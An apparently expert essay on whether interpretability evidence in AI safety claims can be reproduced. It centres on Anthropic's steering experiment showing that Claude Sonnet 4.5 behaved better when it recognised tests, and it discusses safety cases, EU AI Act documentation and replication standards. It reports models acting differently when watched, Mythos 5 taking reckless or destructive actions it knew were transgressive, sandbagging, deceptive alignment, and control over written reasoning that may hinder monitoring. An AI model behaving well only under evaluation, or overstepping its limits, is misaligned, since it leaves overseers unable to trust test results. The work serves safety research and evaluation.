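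Anthropic's researchers collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent the model recognizing a test. Four were sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that had become more active on such tests during training. The researchers found another six SAE features by ad hoc methods, such as checking which features were active when the model mentioned a test. Each of the last four was the difference between activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers then steered the model away from each direction in turn and repeated the tests.

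| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, before steering | Misaligned actions before steering | Misaligned actions after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering along ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions in the workplace scenarios, so the increase in misaligned actions was not a general effect of disturbing the model. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

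It also concluded that, even after steering, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least comparably to earlier Claude models and usually better. The research-sabotage test supports this well, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time there. The workplace scenarios support it less well, because the difference between about 9 responses in 100 and 11 in 100 is too small to rank the two models (the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 5% to 16% and 6% to 19%).

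Another team could reuse much of the method, since the card includes the SAE feature labels and the text of the contrasting prompts. The steering strength would be harder to match. The researchers adjusted it by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbling the output, and used a lower strength in a second experiment with longer conversations, but their description gives neither value. Anthropic acknowledges that setting the strength more systematically would increase confidence in such experiments. Outsiders would also need Anthropic's help to rerun the original experiments, because the company does not release Claude's weights.

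The researchers did vary several other things, including the direction, the test and the version of the model. They did not compare features from a second SAE, although many features do not reappear when an SAE is trained from another seed. Each contrasting direction came from a single pair of prompts, and Noël found that such directions can change a lot with the wording of the prompts. Still, the effect does not depend on one source of directions, because in the longer conversations an SAE feature and a contrasting direction each increased several kinds of bad behaviour.

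Steering had a stronger effect on an earlier snapshot of the model. Steering away from almost any of the directions stopped it from mentioning tests at all, and its rate of misaligned actions in the workplace scenarios sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic takes the smaller effect on the final model as a sign that later training improved its behaviour in ways unrelated to recognising tests. The 14 directions may instead have captured less of the final model's test recognition, in which case the 9% would understate the problem. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

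### Claims in later system cards

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. An intervention like the one on Sonnet 4.5 would be needed to show that this awareness affects what the model does.

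Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, gives some idea of how much weight interpretability analyses carry. It includes them in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment, as a check on the other tests. Anthropic raised its overall estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The summary's main negative finding is also behavioural. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and no long-term strategic deception.

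Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card itself, with some external testing. Outsiders can review the documents more easily than they can repeat the experiments. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is and does not evaluate the models.

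The exact wording of these documents matters too. Three days after publishing a risk assessment in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) narrowed two statements in it. The company specified that certain paragraphs covered only the risks from failures like those seen in Claude Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks, and that it had tested one key component of its monitoring system by attacking it, not the whole system.

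### From a claim to its evidence

A safety case makes such limits easier to see because it separates the claim from the evidence and requires an argument connecting them. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment could form part of a safety case, as in this invented example.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
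| Main claim | The model is acceptably safe to release as an office assistant |
| Supporting claim | It behaves about as well in use as it does in tests |
| Argument | If its good behaviour depended mostly on recognising tests, inhibiting that recognition would reveal much worse behaviour |
| Evidence | After steering, misaligned actions rose from 0% to at most 9% |

Implementation variance in the evidence weakens the argument that relies on it. The 9% figure accurately records what happened with 14 directions at one strength, but the argument holds only if the figure is a fact about the model. If a second competent team chose other directions and got 30%, the same argument would count against the supporting claim, and nothing higher in the safety case could correct that. Behavioural tests could still support the main claim, but the supporting claim was included because the reviewer doubts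 that those tests are enough.

Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for attaching evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. With interpretability evidence, omitting the argument would also omit the assumption that another reasonable analysis would give a similar result, so a reviewer might never think to question that assumption.

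Feakins and colleagues also stress that engineers maintain a safety case throughout a system's life. Suppose a developer finds a feature linked to deception in version 1 of a model, trains a new SAE for version 2 and finds no such feature. The new model may be more honest, or the new SAE may have missed the feature. Training several SAEs to find out adds to the cost of every new version.

### Finding something and finding nothing

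An unstable interpretability tool weakens claims of absence, which rest on findings such as "we found no deceptive mechanism", more than it weakens claims of presence, such as "this feature drives the behaviour".

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a deceptive mechanism. An analyst searches for one with a tool that gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is nothing to find. If the tool finds an existing mechanism with probability d, the chance that one exists after an unsuccessful search is

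0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9 × 0.99]

The table compares a tool that almost always finds the mechanism with one that succeeds on only 30% of runs, as in the earlier SAE example.

| Chance of finding an existing mechanism | Probability that one exists after a find | Probability that one exists after no find |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 77% | 7.3% |

The unreliable tool still provides good evidence when it finds something, but when it finds nothing, the reviewer's estimate barely changes from 10%, and the remaining risk is 13 times as high as with the reliable tool.

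A second team can test a claim that a feature is present by inhibiting the feature and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A claim of absence gives them no component to inhibit, so they have to judge the search itself and estimate how often it would have found such a feature if one existed.

Instability can still weaken a claim of presence if the analyst runs many searches and reports only that at least one succeeded. With ten independent runs of the 30% tool, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 1% to nearly 10%, and a report of at least one success leaves only a 53% probability that the mechanism exists. Anthropic guarded against this in its Sonnet 4.5 experiment by reporting results for all 14 directions and comparing them with random ones.

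The two errors also have different consequences. If the finding about Mythos 5's awareness is wrong, Anthropic has described its own model as worse than it is, whereas a wrong finding of no deception may lead a company to release a deceptive model.

Feakins and colleagues object to arguments from absence on more general grounds. They argue that AI developers tend to call a system safe because they found no problems at deployment. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument. On this view, a better search for deceptive mechanisms would not be a sufficient safety case, because the developer should also explain what in training made deception unlikely.

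Some claims that a mechanism is present depend on an unstated claim that another is absent. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, suggest that a regulator could inspect a model's circuits to confirm that its decision rules comply with anti-discrimination norms. Suppose a bank correctly identifies a circuit that bases loan decisions on income and debt. This finding is reassuring only if no other circuit uses the applicant's nationality.

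### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems that form part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the documentation must contain. Providers must describe the system's "general logic" and key design choices, and assess the technical measures that help the organisations using it interpret its outputs. They must also describe their testing procedures and metrics, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

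Annex IV does not name circuit analysis or any other interpretability method. Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the "obvious source" of evidence for this documentation, which goes further than the text. A provider could probably describe a system's general logic by explaining its architecture, its inputs and what it was designed to optimise. If a provider submitted a circuit as part of its testing, the requirement for test procedures and signed reports would arguably apply. But the Annex does not specify whether those reports must include the ablation method or the seed. It requires details of the AI system's software versions and hardware, but not those of the tools used to analyse it.

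The Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies to decisions based on output from most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not mention circuits either, and an attribution method seems a better fit because it scores the inputs to a single decision. But the "main elements" of a refused loan could then depend on whether the analyst compared the applicant with a typical borrower or with a row of zeros.

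Much of this is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules but left Annex IV unchanged.

| Provision | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Technical documentation for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
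| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 formally, but see below |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act was not postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2027 as the date when the rules classifying Annex III systems as high-risk begin to apply, so the right probably has little practical effect before then. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

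The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amendment also simplifies documentation for smaller companies. Some providers may therefore submit less technical detail.

Models such as Claude come under the separate rules for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and that the Commission gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026. Interpretability results could support such an assessment. For now, their influence on decisions is most visible in developers' own reports, not in the documentation for high-risk systems.

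### How much weight does interpretability bear?

One view is that interpretability is one of several imperfect safeguards, so its variance matters little. Suppose two behavioural checks each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, and an interpretability check misses it 50% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss the model 2% of the time. If unstable settings raise the interpretability check's miss rate to 70%, the combined rate rises only to 2.8%. The September 2026 card is consistent with this view, since incidents, not interpretability, changed the company's estimate of risk.

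Agreement between methods can also compensate for weakness in any one of them. Anthropic had other evidence that Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests. One method compared the model's logits with those of Sonnet 4 and exaggerated the difference:

amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

If a word has a logit of 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, setting α to 1 raises the logit to 3. The amplified model mentioned tests more often, and often earlier in its response. This method uses neither an SAE nor a steering vector, so a poor choice of either could not have produced the result. In the earlier snapshot, four SAE features weakly predicted which of the responses that did not mention a test would be misaligned.

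These results corroborate the claim that the model recognises tests and that this has some influence on its behaviour. They are much weaker evidence of how badly the model would behave without that recognition. The card relies on the steering experiment to estimate that, and the choice of directions and strength matters most there.

Sengupta and colleagues at Lexsi Labs take the opposing view. They argue that AI audits, certification and insurance all need evidence about a model's internal mechanisms, because behavioural tests can miss a model that gives acceptable outputs while pursuing the wrong objective. An insurer, for example, might look for known patterns of deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability methods can be unstable and warn of "explanation theater", persuasive accounts that fail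 under scrutiny. Their proposal still depends on certifiers getting consistent answers when they repeat a test of a circuit, which is doubtful at present given the measured instability of circuit discovery.

Which side is right depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If a model recognises tests and behaves well only then, both behavioural checks in the example above will miss the problem. The chance of missing a dangerous model is then the chance that the interpretability check misses it, which the same instability raises from 50% to 70%. With independent failures, the instability raises the overall chance from 2% to 2.8%.

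More realistic tests would reduce this dependence, and Anthropic concluded from the Sonnet 4.5 work that developers need them. It also recommended making white-box audits, which examine a model's internals, a standard part of testing before release. Behavioural testing has not become easier with newer models. Sonnet 5 can largely tell tests from real use, and Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic treats this control as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor. Interpretability still mostly provides supporting evidence in these documents, but it is already a large part of the argument about whether a model's good behaviour will continue outside a test.

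## Replication standards for interpretability claims

Reviewers need a rule for deciding whether a result like that of the Sonnet 4.5 steering experiment is stable enough to rely on. Several groups of researchers proposed such rules in 2026. Some of the rules set a numerical threshold that the result must meet, and others specify who should check it or what the developer must disclose.

### Thresholds for stability

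Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating a circuit search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and calling the circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8. Two 20-edge circuits must share at least 18 edges to exceed that threshold. GPT-2 small's 20-edge circuit for indirect-object identification falls short at 0.67, equivalent to sharing 16 edges. They call the threshold tentative and would let researchers report a circuit that misses it if they add a caveat.

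The threshold suits claims about particular edges, but it is a poor test of claims about what a circuit does. The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in the largest Pythia model would fail badly, at 0.385, although they kept nearly all their accuracy on new batches. A one-edge circuit for subject-verb agreement scored a perfect 1.00. Bootstrap samples vary only the data, so a circuit that depends on the default order in which ACDC tests edges could still pass.

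*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used four metrics to score the labels that language models wrote for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The study varied the text corpus, the random draw of example passages, the model that wrote the label, and the label's wording. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, so when a paper ranks two SAEs by their scores, the ranking may reflect differences in scoring procedure rather than in the SAEs.

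Their stability check repeats the scoring with one factor changed, by default the random draw, and calculates the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.5, the minimum for a pass, means that half the variation comes from repeating the measurement. None of the four metrics passed when only the draw changed. The highest ICC was 0.35, and two metrics had ICCs slightly below zero on both models. The average scores did not show this, since the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora.

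The check also requires the lists of top-scoring features from two runs to overlap at least twice as much as chance. This is too lenient because, with about 250 features, two top-ten lists that share only one feature already overlap about 2.5 times as much as chance. An analyst who plans to steer with the ten top-scoring features would want far more agreement.

### A minimum share of specifications

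Mahale proposes a rule for claims that a company files with a regulator. The company lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option, and publishes a fixed program that turns a result into a claim. It then runs every combination of settings. The most common claim is "filable" at tolerance α if at least a fraction 1 − α of the combinations produce it. The regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are right.

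Mahale tested tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The circuit claims about GPT-2 small reached 41%. Even the simplest statement, with two possible values, reached only 73%.

A 20% tolerance is looser than it appears. If 80% of specifications agree, two chosen at random will disagree 32% to 36% of the time, depending on how the rest are divided. Under Mahale's own plan, a disagreement rate (flip rate) above 20% counted as evidence of instability, so a claim could be filed even though the plan counted it as unstable. With a 10% tolerance, the flip rate cannot exceed about 19%.

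Another gap in the rule is that it tests the share of the most common claim, which need not be the claim the company files. If 85% of specifications point to the late layers, a company could file "early layers" and still meet the condition as written. The test should use the share of the filed claim.

### Review after publication

Lan and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers now have enough experience to start developing shared standards for experiments. They propose an online platform where researchers post failed replications, small corrections and partial results that would not fill a paper. Guidelines would come from these discussions and stay open to revision. Software would also record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn people who follow a claim when one of its assumptions fails. That would suit safety cases, which developers have to maintain as the evidence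 changes. But the platform depends on volunteers, and Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited any.

Any such platform would have to define its terms. Lan and colleagues use "replication" for repeating exactly the same study and "reproduction" for repeating it under varied conditions, the reverse of the ACM's current usage. Without shared definitions, a rule that required "one replication" would mean different things to different readers.

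One illustrative audit examines an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. The auditors hold the model version, seeds, hardware and code fixed, check the altered prompts, and get similar results on new data, but then notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several components that had seemed important have little or no effect, and the auditors reject the study's central claim.

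The audit shows that a result can pass a rerun and still depend on one analytic choice. However, the auditors assume that the logit difference is the right measure. Suppose "urgent" and "non-urgent" each have a logit of 1 and all other outputs have a combined logit of 2. The probability of "urgent" is then 21%. If a patch lowers the combined logit of the other outputs to 0, that probability rises to 42% while the logit difference stays at zero. The patch would set off an alarm at a hospital whose software raises one at 30%, but would change nothing at a hospital that only compares the two labels. The auditors therefore need to know how the hospital uses the model before they can reject probability as the metric.

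### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set three criteria for using interpretability to evaluate models. A claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible across runs and small changes. And it must predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. They scored four families of methods:

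| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models make their predictions through concepts that human experts have labelled, such as features of a knee X-ray. The table leaves out circuits, activation patching and input attribution. Lee and colleagues also give no rules for assigning the scores, so another team could not check them. The "yes" for probes fits their accuracy better than their directions, which changed considerably with the wording of the prompts in Noël's experiments. Scoring individual claims would be more useful, because one method can support both stable and unstable ones.

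The third criterion can distinguish between interpretations that both meet the stability thresholds. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose a masculine word. It could represent "doctor", which would be a bias, or "male", which would not. Both readings fit every sentence in the training data, and both would reappear in every repeat of the analysis. They lead to different predictions for a sentence about a female doctor, so testing the model on that sentence can show which reading is right.

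### What developers should disclose

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most consequential AI safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require authors to list each safety claim in a paper, along with the model version tested, the test environment and the main uncertainties. Each claim would also fall into one of three tiers.

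| Tier | Who sees the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, not a decision to release a model |

They specify the evidence required for five types of claim. A summary of a test by outside attackers, for example, needs the protocol, the danger threshold and the reasons for choosing it. None of the five is an interpretability claim, but the approach is easy to extend to such claims. A steering result would need the direction, the layer, the token positions, the strength, the prompts and the rules for judging responses. Outsiders trying to repeat the Sonnet 4.5 experiment would lack the steering strength and the model's weights.

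The proposal's main weakness is that it does not reach system cards, which no conference reviews and where developers publish many of their most consequential claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies still want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of research papers, but it gives a company no reason to change its system cards. A regulator or safety-case reviewer could apply the same tiers to system cards directly.

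### A graded standard

Each proposal covers only some of the sources of disagreement. The seven steps below combine them and add checks for the remaining sources.

| Step | What it catches | Main cost | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pin the code and settings | Unstated defaults | Record-keeping | All |
| 2. Test the method on a model with a known answer | Defects, and methods too weak to find what is there | Building the test models | Claims that a mechanism is absent, and any claim from a new method |
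| 3. Compare two independent implementations | Defects and defaults in either program | A second team's time | Any number that a safety case relies on |
| 4. Vary the defensible choices | Conclusions that hold only under some settings | One full analysis per combination | Claims about a mechanism's location, size or effect |
| 5. Resample the data, and retrain any trained tools | Results specific to one batch or seed | About 100 repeats, or several new SAEs or probes | All claims that generalise beyond the tested prompts |
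| 6. Compare with a randomised network or random directions | Results that the method gives even without a learned mechanism | 20 to several hundred extra runs | Claims based on probes, feature labels, circuits or steering |
| 7. Let outsiders rerun the work | Selective reporting and shared blind spots | Access, legal agreements and time | Claims that could decide whether to release a model |

An exploratory paper could complete only steps 1, 5 and 6. A result that is one of several independent safeguards also needs steps 2 to 4 where the table calls for them. If the safety case would fail without the result, the developer should complete all seven steps.

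Software can partly automate the first step. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that flags benchmark results recorded without the temperature (how randomly the model picks words) or the maximum response length. For tests of AI agents, it also requires the test software, the plan and the limits. An interpretability record would need more fields, including library versions, weight processing, number format, replacement method, metric and seed. Such a check can detect missing entries, but it can't verify that the entries are correct.

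In the third step, the teams should set the tolerance in advance, well below the margin by which the claim holds. If their results disagree, a float64 run can separate rounding from other causes. When two gradient methods rank components differently, the teams can patch the components directly. According to Méloux and colleagues, exact scores require two model runs per edge per prompt, so scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs. Checking only 50 disputed edges on the same prompts would take 100,000 runs.

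### Models with known answers

Researchers can test an interpretability method by building a model whose mechanism they know, as with Tracr, and checking whether the method finds it. Lan and colleagues also cite *InterpBench*, a set of semi-synthetic transformers made for evaluating interpretability techniques. However, which circuit is correct depends on the question being asked, which is why Miller and colleagues had to redefine the correct circuit for one Tracr model.

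For claims of absence, the most important thing these tests measure is the chance that a tool finds a mechanism that exists. Measuring it well takes many models. If a tool finds all of 20 planted mechanisms, the developer can be 95% confident only that its success rate is above 86%. To show a success rate above 95% with the same confidence, the tool would have to find 59 out of 59. Planted mechanisms may also be easier to find than ones that emerge in ordinary training, so even a perfect score could overstate the tool's success rate on the latter.

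### The salmon test

The researchers who scanned a dead salmon knew that any brain activity they found had to be false. A network with random weights can play the same role, because it has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. The analyst applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, then calculates

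p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

Two experiments compared probes on a trained BERT model with probes on 20 randomised copies. Probes that predicted whether a film review was favourable beat chance at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, the copies of Pythia-160M kept their trained word vectors but had random weights in the later blocks. Probes for the location of a place beat chance on the word vectors alone, and probes on the trained model's final layers clearly beat those on the randomised ones. Keeping the word vectors made the test stricter, because it measured what the later layers had added.

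With 20 copies, p cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. An analyst who probes 12 layers and applies a Bonferroni correction needs a p of about 0.004 or lower, which takes at least 239 copies. Analysts should not skip the correction, because the dead salmon fMRI result came from failing to correct for multiple tests.

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". Many incompatible explanations of the same trained network can do it. The bar is even lower for claims about complex behaviour, because a language model with random weights produces gibberish and has no such behaviour to explain. For steering, random directions in the trained model are a harder comparison. Anthropic used ten random directions, so this formula could not have given a p-value below 0.09.

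### One claim through all seven steps

Suppose a developer claims that its model takes harmful actions in at most 10% of office scenarios when it does not recognise that it is being tested. The evidence is one experiment in which the developer steered the model away from a direction for test recognition, and the model then acted harmfully in 6 of 200 scenarios (3%). All numbers in this example are invented.

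The developer first reruns the code and gets 9 harmful actions instead of 6. The prompt template inserts the current date, as in the Llama 3.2 case. With the date fixed, the count returns to 6.

For the known-answer test, the developer trains a copy of the model to act harmfully in 40% of scenarios when it does not recognise a test. Steering this copy produces harmful actions in 28% of them, so the method misses 30% of the planted effect. If it misses the same share in the real model, the true rate is about 4%, still well below the limit.

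A second team then writes its own steering program from the published description. The teams agree in advance that their verdicts may differ on at most 4 of the 200 scenarios. The verdicts differ on 19, because one program adds the steering vector at every token and the other adds it only at the end of the prompt. Once both programs add it at every token, the verdicts differ on 2, with 6 harmful actions under one program and 8 under the other.

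Both token positions are defensible, so the developer tests each with eight directions and three strengths, for 48 combinations. The rate is 10% or less in 41 of them (85%) and 16% in the worst. Under Mahale's rule, the claim would pass at a tolerance of 20% but not at 10%. However, a majority is the wrong test for a claim of "at most 10%", because each of the seven exceptions is evidence against the limit as long as the model's output stays coherent.

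The worst of 48 results is probably partly due to luck, so the developer tests the same combination on 400 new scenarios and finds 52 harmful actions (13%, 95% confidence interval 10% to 17%). None of 99 random directions produces harmful actions in more than 2% of the same scenarios (p = 0.01), so the harm does not come from disturbing the model in general.

Finally, outside evaluators run 300 of their own scenarios on the developer's premises. They count 48 harmful actions, or 16%, with an interval of 12% to 21%, so the claim that the rate is at most 10% has failed. If steering misses 30% of the effect here too, the true rate could be 19% to 23%. A developer who stopped after the third step would have reported 3% or 4%.

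The original experiment took 200 scenario runs, the 48 combinations took 9,600, and the random directions took 39,600. The developer could have avoided most of the 39,600 runs by testing fewer random directions, but the p-value would have been weaker.

### Objections

*Closed weights prevent outside reruns.* Most developers of the strongest models do not release their weights, and an outsider cannot steer a model or record its activations through an ordinary chat interface. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes and independent evaluators such as METR host confidential reviews. For step 7, the evaluators would need to run their own code on the model as well as read documents in confidence. They could do this on the developer's computers without taking a copy of the weights. Capacity is a harder problem, because the proposed pilot would handle at most five papers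 a year and, as Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge, the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the companies under review. Their proposal to exclude anyone who had worked with the company in the previous five years would shrink the pool further. If no outsider can get access, the developer should weaken the claim, as in the restricted tier.

*Developers can game the list of defensible choices.* In Mahale's data, all the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges gave the same claim, so a developer that declared only large circuits defensible would score 100% with a nearly worthless claim. A developer could also pad the list with near-duplicates of settings that agree with it. Requiring a citation for each option helps only a little, since published papers contain options of every kind. A better defence is to have the outside evaluators choose part of the list and the developer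 register the rest before running anything. The developer should also report the results for each setting separately, which would expose padding.

*A fixed standard may lock in a poor method.* If a regulator had required zero ablation years ago, developers might still be using it. Fixing one setting would not bring much agreement either, because Mahale's flip rate stayed at 59% when every specification used the same metric. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines should be minimal and easy to revise. The seven steps partly meet this aim by prescribing tests instead of methods, so a developer could adopt a new ablation method at once if it did better on models with known answers. The thresholds could still become outdated, and a company that had built its procedures around them would have a reason to resist changes.

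Any standard based on agreement can miss errors that all the implementations share. Captum and tangermeme, for example, returned the same wrong attributions for BPNet. Tests with known answers and randomised networks catch some shared errors, but neither would show whether the neuron in the translation model represents "doctor" or "male". To find out, the developer has to state in advance what the explanation predicts for a new kind of input and then test that prediction. A safety case that relies on a mechanism should include at least one such prediction, preferably about an input for which the rival explanations predict different results.
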